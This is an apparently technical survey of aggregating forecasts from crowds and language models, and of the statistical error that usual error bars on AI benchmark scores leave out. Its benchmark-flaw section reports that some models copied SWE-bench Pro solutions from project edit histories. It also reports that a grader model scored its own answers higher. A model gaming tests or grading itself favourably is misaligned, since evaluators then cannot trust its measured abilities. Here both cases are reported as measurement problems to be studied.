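In a large crowd that fits the model, multiplying the gap by ψ scales the error from shared information by 1 − ψpw. With ψ = 2, this factor lies between −1 and 1 for all values of p and w, so the neutral pivot can overshoot but is never expected to be less accurate than the simple average. Rilling proves that 2 is the largest multiplier with this guarantee. He also calculates that the neutral pivot is closer than the minimal pivot to the ideal answer in about 94% of cases. This calculation treats every value of p and of w from 0 to 1 as equally likely, more for convenience than because real crowds are known to be like that.

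The neutral pivot had a lower error than the simple average on all twelve experimental datasets and was the best of seven methods on eight of them. It reduced the typical error by 9% for estimates of the calories in pictured meals, 13% for grocery prices and 25% for the easiest of five sets of general knowledge questions, but by less than 1% for the round of 64 in a college basketball tournament. The best multiplier, calculated with knowledge of the answers, was above 2 in nine datasets and reached 7.8 for grocery prices, so the neutral pivot usually corrected too little.

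The "surprising overshoot", a competing method, uses the same two questions to find the share of people whose prediction of the others' average estimate was above the actual average. If that share is 70%, its answer is the 30th percentile of the estimates. This method did better than the neutral pivot on four datasets, including one in which everyone with private information had seen the same extra coin flips.

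Those shared flips break pivoting's assumption that private errors are independent and so cancel. The guarantee no longer applies when informed people all have the same private source, although the neutral pivot still did slightly better than the average in that experiment. Pivoting does poorly in crowds of about five, where chance errors in f and g can be larger than the gap between them. People must also be able to judge what others will say. If they overestimate how much others agree with them, the gap and the correction will both be too small.

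The three analysts show both the value and the limits of the second question. If each has a separate report and knows that the others do too, each will see a 62.5% chance that another analyst says 75% and a 37.5% chance that they say 25%, so their average prediction will be about 56%. The minimal pivot then gives 94%, close to the correct 96%. The neutral pivot gives 112.5%, which has to be cut to 100%, and that is far too confident for a panel of three. If the analysts all read the same report and know it, each will predict that the others will say 75%, and both pivots leave the average at 75%. This happens even if the report is misleading, so pivoting doesn't correct that error.

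## Language models as a crowd of forecasters

Language models can answer a forecasting question in seconds, so a large panel of them costs little to run. One way to build a panel is to ask a single model the same question many times. The model draws each word or part of a word in its answer at random from a probability distribution, so its forecast varies from one attempt to the next. Another way is to ask several models, usually from different companies.

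Two more symbols show which errors each kind of panel can cancel. Write the error of model i on question j, at attempt k, as

e_ijk = m + c_j + d_ij + u_ijk

Here m is the constant error that all the models share, c_j is the shared error that changes from question to question, d_ij is the rest of model i's average error on that question, and u_ijk is the variation between its attempts. Averaging many attempts by one model cancels only u_ijk. Averaging across models also cancels much of d_ij. For instance, one model may confuse two companies with similar names at every attempt, while another model gets it right. If all the models learned the same false figure from the same news reports, the error is in c_j and neither kind of averaging removes it.

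### Three models and 568 questions

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes/no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. All the questions had resolved between 2019 and 2025. Each model saw a question's title and background and gave a probability, without searching for news. Spiro defined the error as this probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlations between the models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74 for the three pairs, with a mean of 0.77.

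The models may have learned some of the answers in training. Spiro therefore flagged the 154 questions that all three models got right with more than 95% confidence. Without these questions, the mean correlation was 0.78. This check misses answers that only one or two of the models had learned, and it removes questions that were simply easy.

With a correlation of 0.77, the effective number of forecasts from the three models is 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2. Spiro gives 1.3, which is the limit as the number of such models grows.

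Averaging the three models would still have improved the Brier score. Spiro's figures for each model's accuracy, bias and correlations imply a score of about 0.150 for the average, compared with 0.161 for the best model and 0.175 for a typical one.

### How yes/no outcomes raise the correlation

A high correlation between errors on yes/no questions need not mean that the forecasters share a bias. Let q be the best probability anyone could have given with the available information, and o the outcome. The error of forecaster i is then

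p_i − o = (p_i − q) + (q − o)

The first bracket is the forecaster's misjudgment. The second is unavoidable and the same for every forecaster. If the right forecast is that a football team has a 60% chance of winning, and the team loses, three perfect forecasters all have an error of +0.6. Over many such matches, their errors have a correlation of 1.

The unavoidable part of a forecast's error has variance q(1 − q), where q is the right forecast. Suppose each forecaster misjudges every question by 10 percentage points, up or down at random and independently of the others. On questions where the right forecast is 50%, their errors have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.01), or 0.96. The correlation is 0.90 where the right forecast is 90%, and zero where the outcome is certain in advance. The same forecasters can therefore appear closely related or unrelated, depending on the questions.

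In the paper's data, the three models' errors have an average variance of about 0.162 and an average covariance of about 0.125, which gives a correlation of about 0.77. On the same questions, the Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084. That score includes the crowd's own misjudgments, so the part that was unpredictable from what the crowd knew can be at most 0.084. Subtracting 0.084 from both the variance and the covariance lowers the correlation to about 0.52. The models' misjudgments, measured against what the crowd knew, therefore had a correlation between 0.52 and 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.2 to 1.5 independent ones.

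But unlike the models, people in the crowd could follow the news, so some events they predicted may have been unforeseeable from a title and a short background. If the unpredictable part was 0.125 for the models, their misjudgments were uncorrelated. The raw correlation of 0.77 is the right figure for calculating how much averaging improves the Brier score, but it does not measure how much bias the models share.

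The average errors are better evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated the probability of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, too much to attribute to chance if the questions are independent.

Spiro also compares the models' correlation of 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, citing *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014) for the human figure. That paper introduces its subject with numerical judgments, such as forecasts of next quarter's unemployment rate. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012), an earlier manuscript by the same team (Mannes, Soll and Larrick), used 40 sets of numerical estimates from laboratory studies and about 28,000 economic forecasts. Errors in numerical estimates like these are not comparable with the gap between a probability and a yes/no outcome.

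A fair comparison would use individual people's forecasts on the same 568 questions, but Spiro did not analyse such forecasts. The range is also too low for some human experts, such as the American economists whose growth forecasts had an error correlation of about 0.8.

### Have the models' errors spread to people?

If many people consult the same few models, the models' errors could become part of the human crowd's shared error. Spiro looked for this effect in 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but they also moved towards the eventual outcomes. After allowing for the movement towards the outcomes, the crowd had closed about 2% of its gap with the models, with a 95% interval from −3% to 7%. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so the result is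 weak evidence that people were unaffected.

Spiro then compared average errors in five subject areas. The crowd's errors correlated strongly with the models' before ChatGPT (0.87) but not afterwards (−0.28). Spiro suggests that the models learned existing human biases from their training data.

A simpler explanation is that unusually few of the 16 early technology questions happened to resolve "yes", which would make both people and models seem to have overestimated technology. The paper also lists only one set of model errors for the two periods combined, and about three-quarters of the questions come from before the launch. This alone would make the models' errors look more like the crowd's earlier errors than its later ones.

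### Guessing quantities

Questions with a fixed numerical answer avoid the problem of unpredictable outcomes. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) used Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity such as the amount of coffee drunk at a conference. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 problems from 15 small models that anyone can download. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of +1.

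Errors had a correlation of 0.906 between two answers from the same model, compared with 0.591 between answers from different models. If the models' errors have similar variances, about 59% of the error variance is common to the models, 32% is specific to one model, and 9% varies between attempts. Thirty answers from one model are then worth 1.1 independent answers, while one answer from each of thirty models would be worth about 1.7.

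The table shows how much different panels reduced the typical error.

| Panel | Compared with | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 answers from one model | One answer | 1.7% |
| 5 copies of one model, after three rounds including debate | One answer | 2.1% |
| 5 models of similar accuracy | 5 answers from one model | 6.6% |
| 30 answers with independent errors and no bias on any question (simulated) | One answer | 74–79% |

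Debate brought the copies into close agreement without making them much more accurate. The typical spread within a team fell by 93%, but the error shared by a model's answers to a question barely changed. Models that revised their own answers without seeing the others' improved about as much. Making each model's answers more random increased the spread more than fourfold but changed the team's error by at most about 1%.

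Part of the shared error is a pull towards roughly one million, with all 15 models overestimating small quantities and underestimating large ones. This pull accounts for about 17% of a typical model's question-level error. Mistakes in the answer key would also look like shared error, since every model would miss the supposed answer in the same direction. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of the answers as possibly wrong, and removing those answers made little difference.

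None of the 4,928 possible mixtures of models was significantly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model. The models differed so much in accuracy that adding weaker ones usually hurt the forecast more than their variety helped it. These were small models with their extended reasoning switched off, and a single answer was within a factor of about three of the truth on only 12% to 34% of problems. The exact percentages may therefore not apply to the strongest current models.

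### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. On Helm, a public leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the models agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choices.

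Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. On Helm, the regression by Kim and colleagues predicts 60% agreement between two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy raises predicted agreement by only about 5 percentage points. One Google model and one from the company Writer have no publicly known connection, yet they gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

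Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that also allows for how confident the models are:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models pick the same option if each draws its answer from its own stated probabilities. Expected agreement is that chance for two unrelated models of the same accuracy. Two models that are each right 80% of the time on ten-option questions would agree on about 64% of questions by chance. If they agree on 75%, κ is about 0.3. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracy alone would produce.

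Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. On both tests they used, models in the more accurate bands were more similar to each other. One possible reason is that accurate models fail mainly on hard questions with tempting wrong answers, but similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions.

The two studies are less independent than they appear, because both used the Hugging Face leaderboard. They also tested knowledge and reasoning rather than forecasting. Better models still make fewer mistakes, so a panel of them will usually be more accurate. But if the pattern extends to forecasts, more of the panel's remaining error will be shared.

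*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, which the paper cites as a sign that the group has the knowledge to answer but voting fails to use it. However, if the questions had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

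### When combining forecasts still helps

Current forecasting systems gain from mixing models. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) worked out how best to divide five forecasts among five models on 113 yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament. All the models used the same search results. On the scoring scale, always saying 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100.

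Of the 101 ways tested to divide the forecasts among models, the best took two from a model trained specially for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Leaving out Grok 4 worsened the score by about 1.7 points, although it was the third most accurate model on its own. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro worsened it by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were so similar that either model could replace the other.

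Aitchison and colleagues chose the best mix using the same questions they scored it on, and they give no confidence intervals, so its advantage is probably somewhat overstated. They also measured the distance between the models' forecasts rather than the correlation of their errors. Measuring distance avoids the problem with yes/no questions but, like any measure of disagreement, misses errors that all five models share.

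Since 2024, Metaculus has run tournaments for forecasting bots, which are programs that gather news and query language models. In the autumn of 2025, 86% of the prize-winning bots combined several forecasts. The winners also used more sources and spent more on each question, so combining forecasts may not be why they won. In two small tests, Metaculus found almost no improvement from asking one model to adopt several personalities, as we would expect if the personalities share most of the model's errors.

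Metaculus also adjusted bots' probabilities to fit past outcomes, which improved their Brier scores on yes/no questions by an average of 0.016. Such an adjustment can correct a constant bias.

A team of professional forecasters outscored the combined forecasts of a team of the best bots in all four quarterly comparisons between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and the margin was statistically significant in three. Professionals still led individual bots in May 2026, though the gap had narrowed.

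Varying the evidence can help, as can varying the models. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that discussion improved forecasts in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of one model. Giving each member different evidence also led to more substantial revisions than giving everyone the same evidence.

The survey also describes a preregistered experiment in which AI assistance made people's forecasts more accurate, even when the researchers told the assistant to be overconfident. The average forecast of a crowd of assisted people could still become less accurate. In an invented example, 20 people have errors with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.2, so the variance of their average is 0.24. If they all use the same assistant, each person's variance might fall to 0.75 while the correlation rises to 0.4. Each person would forecast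 better, but the variance of the average would rise to 0.32.

### Intervals from language models

Combining models also does little to correct intervals that are too narrow. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions, such as the size of the world's silver shortage in 2025. The models could search a fixed collection of about 320,000 news articles. Coverage ranged from 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the errors were normally distributed, the intervals would need to be 1.3 to 1.9 times as wide to reach 90% coverage.

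The shortfall was largest for large quantities. Most models' intervals contained more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. Stating the desired confidence level raised coverage. GPT-5.4's coverage was 75% when the instructions specified a 90% interval and 68% when they gave no level. More reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73% but did not change GPT-5.1's.

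Qin and Andriushchenko tested each model separately, but the earlier formulas give a rough estimate of the coverage a panel could achieve. Suppose five models each give 90% intervals that cover only 70% of outcomes, and their errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6, close to the figure for different models in the Fermi study. Averaging the lower ends and the upper ends gives an interval of the same width around a more accurate forecast, which raises coverage to about 79%. With an unlimited number of such models, coverage would reach only 82%. If an analyst instead treated the five models as independent and divided the width by √5, coverage would fall to about 43%.

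## What error bars on AI evaluation scores leave out

A benchmark score is also an average, taken over a model's marks on many questions instead of several people's forecasts. On most benchmarks, a model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the score is the percentage it gets right. Chance in the selection of questions affects the score less as the number of questions grows. But a strict grader, an awkward prompt or a faulty answer key can shift the marks on many questions in the same direction, and adding more questions of the same kind does not remove that shift.

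### From questions to an error bar

AI developers have often published scores without error bars. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out how to calculate them with methods that other sciences already use for experiments. Miller treats the questions as random draws from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar questions. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

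√[p(1 − p)/n]

If a model gets 70% of 1,000 questions right, its score has a standard error of 1.45 percentage points and a 95% interval from 67.2% to 72.8%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this formula usually gives intervals that are much too narrow when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions. If a model correctly answers all 20 questions on a benchmark, for example, the formula gives a standard error of zero, while an exact binomial interval extends down to 83%.

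The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong. Miller corrects for this by adding a term for related questions:

Clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) × Σ(s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

Here s_i is the mark on question i, s̄ is the average mark, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions from the same group. If marks within a group tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller's table gives both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last column gives the effective number of questions, which is the actual number divided by the square of the ratio between the two standard errors.

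| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Effective number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM (maths in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives a much less precise score.

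A language model may also get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next, so the variance of its score comes partly from the choice of questions and partly from randomness in its answers. Asking each question K times and averaging the results divides the second part by K. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Two answers per question then reduce the total variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

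Evaluators can make a model's answers less random by lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how often it gives answers other than the most probable one. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise. On true/false questions like those in the example, a temperature of zero raises a 60% chance of a correct answer to 100% and lowers a 40% chance to 0%. This eliminates the variance from the answers but triples the variance from the questions, and asking each question repeatedly can no longer reduce the total variance.

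### Comparing two models

When two models answer the same questions, easy questions raise both scores and hard ones lower both. Subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question removes much of this shared variation, just as subtracting one forecast from another removes the error they share.

Suppose both models score about 70% on 1,000 questions. Treating their scores as independent gives the difference a standard error of 2.05 points. If their marks have a correlation of 0.5, the earlier formula for the variance of a difference, 2σ²(1 − ρ), gives a paired standard error of 1.45 points.

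Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks and found that the standard error of the difference between two models' scores was usually close to that of one model's score. For equally accurate models, this implies a correlation of about 0.5 between their scores. Randomness in the models' answers usually contributed more to the standard error of the difference than the choice of questions, so repeated attempts at each question are well worthwhile.

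HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, Wang calculates that a difference in scores must reach about 11 points to be statistically significant if the analyst treats the scores as independent. Pairing the scores lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with many answers per question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

A reanalysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions, shows why better statistics may still not settle a ranking. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) compared nine models and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, each between 0.8 and 1.3 points, were not significant after correcting for all 36 possible comparisons. Chandrahas had only the total scores, so could not pair the models' marks on each question. By Wang's rule of thumb, the paired standard errors would be about 0.25 to 0.4 points,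 and all three gaps would probably be significant.

But the table that Chandrahas used does not show whether all nine models took the test under the same conditions. In a separate experiment on 200 MMLU questions, described below, four reasonable prompt wordings produced accuracies from 83.9% to 85.3%. That range is wider than any of the three gaps, and adding more questions would not shrink a score difference caused by the prompts.

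### Adding the prompt and the grader

A fuller error bar includes every choice that the evaluator could reasonably have made differently. In simplified form, the variance of a score is

σ²_question/n + σ²_answer/(nK) + σ²_prompt/V + σ²_grader/G

where n is the number of questions, K the number of answers to each, V the number of prompt wordings and G the number of graders. Each term shrinks only when the evaluator uses more of the things in its denominator. Since n does not appear in the last two terms, they remain unchanged however many questions the benchmark has.

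The grader term matters most for open-ended tasks, such as giving advice, where another language model often grades the answers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 such questions once each and scores 70% with one AI grader. Graders differ in strictness, which shifts the score by offsets with a standard deviation of 4 points. The questions and answers together contribute 1.45 points, so the total standard error is √(1.45² + 4²), or 4.25 points. With four graders whose offsets are independent, it falls to √(1.45² + 4²/4), or about 2.5 points.

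| Questions | Standard error without the grader term | Total with one grader | Coverage of the usual 95% interval with one grader | Total with four graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.58 | 6.08 | 86% | 5.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 4.25 | 50% | 2.47 |
| 10,000 | 0.46 | 4.03 | 18% | 2.05 |

With one grader, expanding a benchmark from 1,000 to 10,000 questions barely reduces the total error, but it lowers the coverage of the usual interval from 50% to 18%. Adding three graders reduces the error far more, though the benefit would be smaller if the graders shared biases, such as favoring long answers. If their offsets had a correlation of 0.5, four graders would reduce the total error only to about 3.5 points.

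The interval should include the 4 points if the score is meant to measure the quality of the answers, because the choice of grader was then partly arbitrary. It should leave them out if the score is meant only to predict how this particular grader would mark more answers of the same kind.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) calls the combined uncertainty "total evaluation error", after the "total survey error" that survey researchers study. Messing's formula also has terms for interactions, such as when a grader is strict only about certain questions. When Messing applied it to safety ratings and to judgments of political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the corrected intervals were about two to three times as wide.

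In the safety example, three AI graders assessed 141 answers from four models. Differences in the graders' overall strictness accounted for 44% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements about particular answers for another 17%. The wording of the prompt on its own accounted for less than 0.5%. These percentages are rough, because three graders are too few to show how much graders vary in general. If graders' overall strictness were normally distributed, a 95% interval for its true standard deviation would run from about half to six times the value estimated from three graders.

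The MMLU experiment mentioned above had no grader, because MMLU has an answer key. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and the prompt for less than 3%, so the usual error bar leaves out much less on a test like this. However, Messing had excluded a fifth prompt that led to many cut-off responses because it did not tell models to answer with a letter. Scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt's share to 70%. The size of the prompt term therefore depends heavily on which prompts count as reasonable.

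Messing also tested how coverage changes with the amount of data, using 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. Three AI graders marked each match using five prompts. An interval based on one grader and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 matches but only 78% with 2,000. Messing treated the average over all three graders and five prompts as the true value. That average includes any bias they share, so coverage of human voters' judgments could be even lower.

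### When only the answers vary

Some published error bars are even narrower than usual because they measure only how much the score changes when the model attempts the same questions again. They leave out variation from the choice of questions, as well as from the prompt and the grader. According to Messing, MLE-bench and PaperBench, two tests of AI research skills, report intervals of this kind. So do OpenAI's system cards, which acknowledge that the method can make intervals too narrow.

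Wang accepts this method when only the particular questions matter, as with a list of famous unsolved problems. For most benchmarks, though, users care about how well a model would do on similar tasks. If a model always solves the same 50 of 100 problems, its score never changes between attempts, but it could easily solve 45 or 55 of another 100.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests AI agents on 89 tasks, and its published intervals reflect only repeated attempts at those tasks. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models using six harnesses, the programs through which a model uses tools and carries out a task. The published intervals separated four of the 16 neighbouring pairs in the ranking, but none remained separate after Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and harness. The question of what to vary also arises with METR's intervals for time horizons, which the next section examines.

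The missing terms also let developers inflate scores. Messing cites a case in which 27 private variants of Llama 4 competed in Chatbot Arena and only the best result was published. If 27 variants are equally good and the noise is normally distributed, the best score will be about two standard deviations too high on average.

More data reduces this inflation only if it reduces the noise. In Messing's sample of 4,676 matches, picking the best of 27 variants would add 45 points to a model's Elo rating (a scale borrowed from chess) with human voters and 56 points with one AI grader and one prompt. With the 3,464 votes per model typical of the live site, the projected inflation falls to 10 points with human voters but only to 41 with the single AI grader. Averaging over three graders and five prompts would reduce it to 7 points.

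### How much depends on the grader

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, measured how much the choice of grader contributes to score variance on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations scored from 1 to 10. Five models answered the questions, and the same five graded all the answers. With one answer per question and one grader, differences in the graders' average strictness accounted for more than 94% of the variance in each model's score. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the choice of grader contributed a standard deviation of 0.65 points, compared with 0.12 for everything else combined.

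A grader's strictness matters less if the same grader marks every model. In Zhu and colleagues' table of scores, four of the five graders scored Gemini 3 Flash 0.11 to 0.19 points above GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.2 scored its own answers 0.47 points above Gemini's. The gap between the two models had a standard deviation of about 0.25 across graders, less than half that of either model's score, so most of the strictness cancelled when the models were compared. GPT-5.2's apparent preference for its own answers did not cancel, and it was enough to reverse the ranking when GPT-5.2 was the grader.

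Almost none of the graders' error cancelled in the comparison between Gemini and the much weaker Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemini's lead ranged from zero when Qwen was the grader to 2.7 points when Gemini was the grader. Qwen gave all five models nearly the same score, which compressed the differences between them instead of shifting every score equally.

Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the graders so that each marks an equal share of the answers. The differences in their average strictness then cancel, and the evaluation requires no more grading than using a single grader. They tested this by repeatedly drawing subsets of the data, with five grader calls per question, and checking whether the top-ranked model was the one the full panel ranked first.

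| Method on MT-Bench | Share of draws with a different top model |
|---|---|
| One grader for everything | 51% |
| A random grader for each answer | 33% |
| All five graders for each answer | 27% |
| Rotating graders | 20% |

A ranking can be stable even when graders account for much of the variance in scores. On MindEval, a test of mental health support, the grader was also by far the largest source of variance, but four of the five graders ranked the models in the same order. Using a single grader instead of the full panel changed the top model in only 20% of draws. Both experiments treated the panel's average as the correct answer. If all five graders overrate confident answers, rotating among them preserves that bias, and only a comparison with human experts or known answers can reveal it.

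### Flawed questions

Mistakes in the benchmark itself also affect every model's score. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems maintained by the research group Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the June update addressed errors in 42% of problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338.

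The old error bars did not reflect this. Before the update, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page listed Gemini 3 Pro's score on the 290 private problems in the three easier tiers as 38%, plus or minus 3 points. That margin estimates how much the score would vary on another 290 problems from the same process, with the usual share of mistakes. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that after the correction, scores were higher across the board but the ranking of models was similar. A later section covers how such a jump can also make forecasts of future scores inaccurate.

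Software benchmarks have had similar problems. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks that human reviewers had already checked. Useful Machines reports that OpenAI audited 138 tasks its o3 model did not solve consistently and found material problems in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If none of those tasks accepted a correct solution, the highest score a model could honestly earn would be about 84%. The best published score had reached 80.9%, so the benchmark may have had little room left to measure improvement.

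OpenAI did not audit a random sample, so the 59.4% does not apply to all 500 tasks. The 16% is a minimum for the whole benchmark, since some of the other 362 tasks may also have flaws, possibly of another kind, such as tests that accept wrong solutions.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. But a later OpenAI audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too. According to NeuronFeed, the audited public set has 731 tasks, and the faults include tests that accept only one particular implementation. The usual standard error for a score of 50% on 731 tasks is 1.8 points. If no model could pass the broken tasks, one that solves 70% of the sound tasks would score only 49%.

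### Which errors cancel in a comparison

Flawed questions can change the size of one model's lead over another without changing their ranking. In the invented example below, model A can solve 80% of a benchmark's questions and model B can solve 70%. The example assumes that a model always gives the expected answer to a question it has seen in training, and that flawed or familiar questions are otherwise no harder than the rest.

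| Error in the benchmark | A's score | B's score | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 70% | 10 |
| The grader adds 4 points to every score | 84% | 74% | 10 |
| 30% of questions reject every answer | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| Both models have seen 20% of the questions | 84% | 76% | 8 |
| Only B has seen 20% of the questions | 80% | 76% | 4 |
| Only B has seen 40% of the questions | 80% | 82% | −2 |

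An error cancels completely from the difference between two scores only if it shifts both equally. Broken questions multiply both scores by the same factor, so the order stays the same but the lead shrinks. This fits what happened to FrontierMath, where corrections raised the scores and left the ranking mostly unchanged.

A mistake in a single question can favour one model over another. In January 2026, Epoch AI fixed two problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, which then had 48 private problems worth about 2 points each. When Epoch AI re-marked old answers to the first problem, only five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 gained credit. When it reran the stronger models on the corrected second problem, only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. The old scores could therefore have understated those two versions' lead over other companies' models by up to 4 points.

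Technical failures can have the same effect. Epoch AI marked three of Gemini 3 Pro's 48 answers in that tier as wrong because of repeated connection errors. Those three problems were worth about 6 points, as much as the standard error of its score. Grok 4 had connection errors on eight of the 48 problems, and Epoch AI's procedure generally counted such answers as wrong. These failures lower only the affected models' scores.

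Contamination, where a model has seen a benchmark's questions or answers in training, is usually the hardest of these errors to cancel because models differ in what they have seen. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from public software projects, which developers also use as training data, and OpenAI described the benchmark as increasingly contaminated in a February 2026 article. Models can also find answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some copied solutions to SWE-bench Pro tasks from the projects' edit histories. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped the benchmark for that reason.

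Pairing the marks does not correct such an advantage and can make a false result look more certain. Suppose two equally good models would each score 70% on 1,000 questions, but one was trained on a fifth of them and scores 76%. With a paired standard error of about 1.4 points, its 6-point lead is more than four standard errors from zero. With ten times as many questions from the same source, the lead would still be 6 points but would be more than 13 standard errors from zero.

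Detecting the advantage requires new questions that neither model could have seen. If the suspect model's score falls from 76% on the old questions to 67% on the new ones, while the other model's falls from 70% to 67%, the new questions are probably about 3 points harder, and contamination likely accounts for the other 6 points of the suspect model's fall.

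## Measured example: METR's time horizons

METR, a research non-profit, compares AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a skilled human would take. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. Its 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds in 80% of them. The system usually finishes a task several times faster than a person would, so neither figure measures how long the system itself works.

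METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% time horizon of 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Even this wide interval includes only some of the errors that could affect the estimate.

### From task results to a time horizon

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks range in length from one second to more than 20 hours and form about 80 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks.

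METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of a task. METR pays skilled professionals to do the task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If it has no reliable time for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check. The AI system then attempts each task about six to eight times, and each attempt passes or fails.

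METR fits a separate curve to each system's results:

Probability of success = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 2 hours and β is 1, the system has a 67% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 33% chance of completing a four-hour task. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which in this case is 30 minutes.

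METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a family of one, rather than 16 times.

A model's chance of solving a particular task as long as its 50% horizon can be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's earlier suite. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed every attempt at about another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating the same tasks therefore adds little information about the horizon, and testing new tasks adds much more.

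### What the bootstrap redraws

METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap, which draws new samples from the existing data. For each sample, it picks task families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then picks tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks in the same way, and fits the curve again. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons forms the interval.

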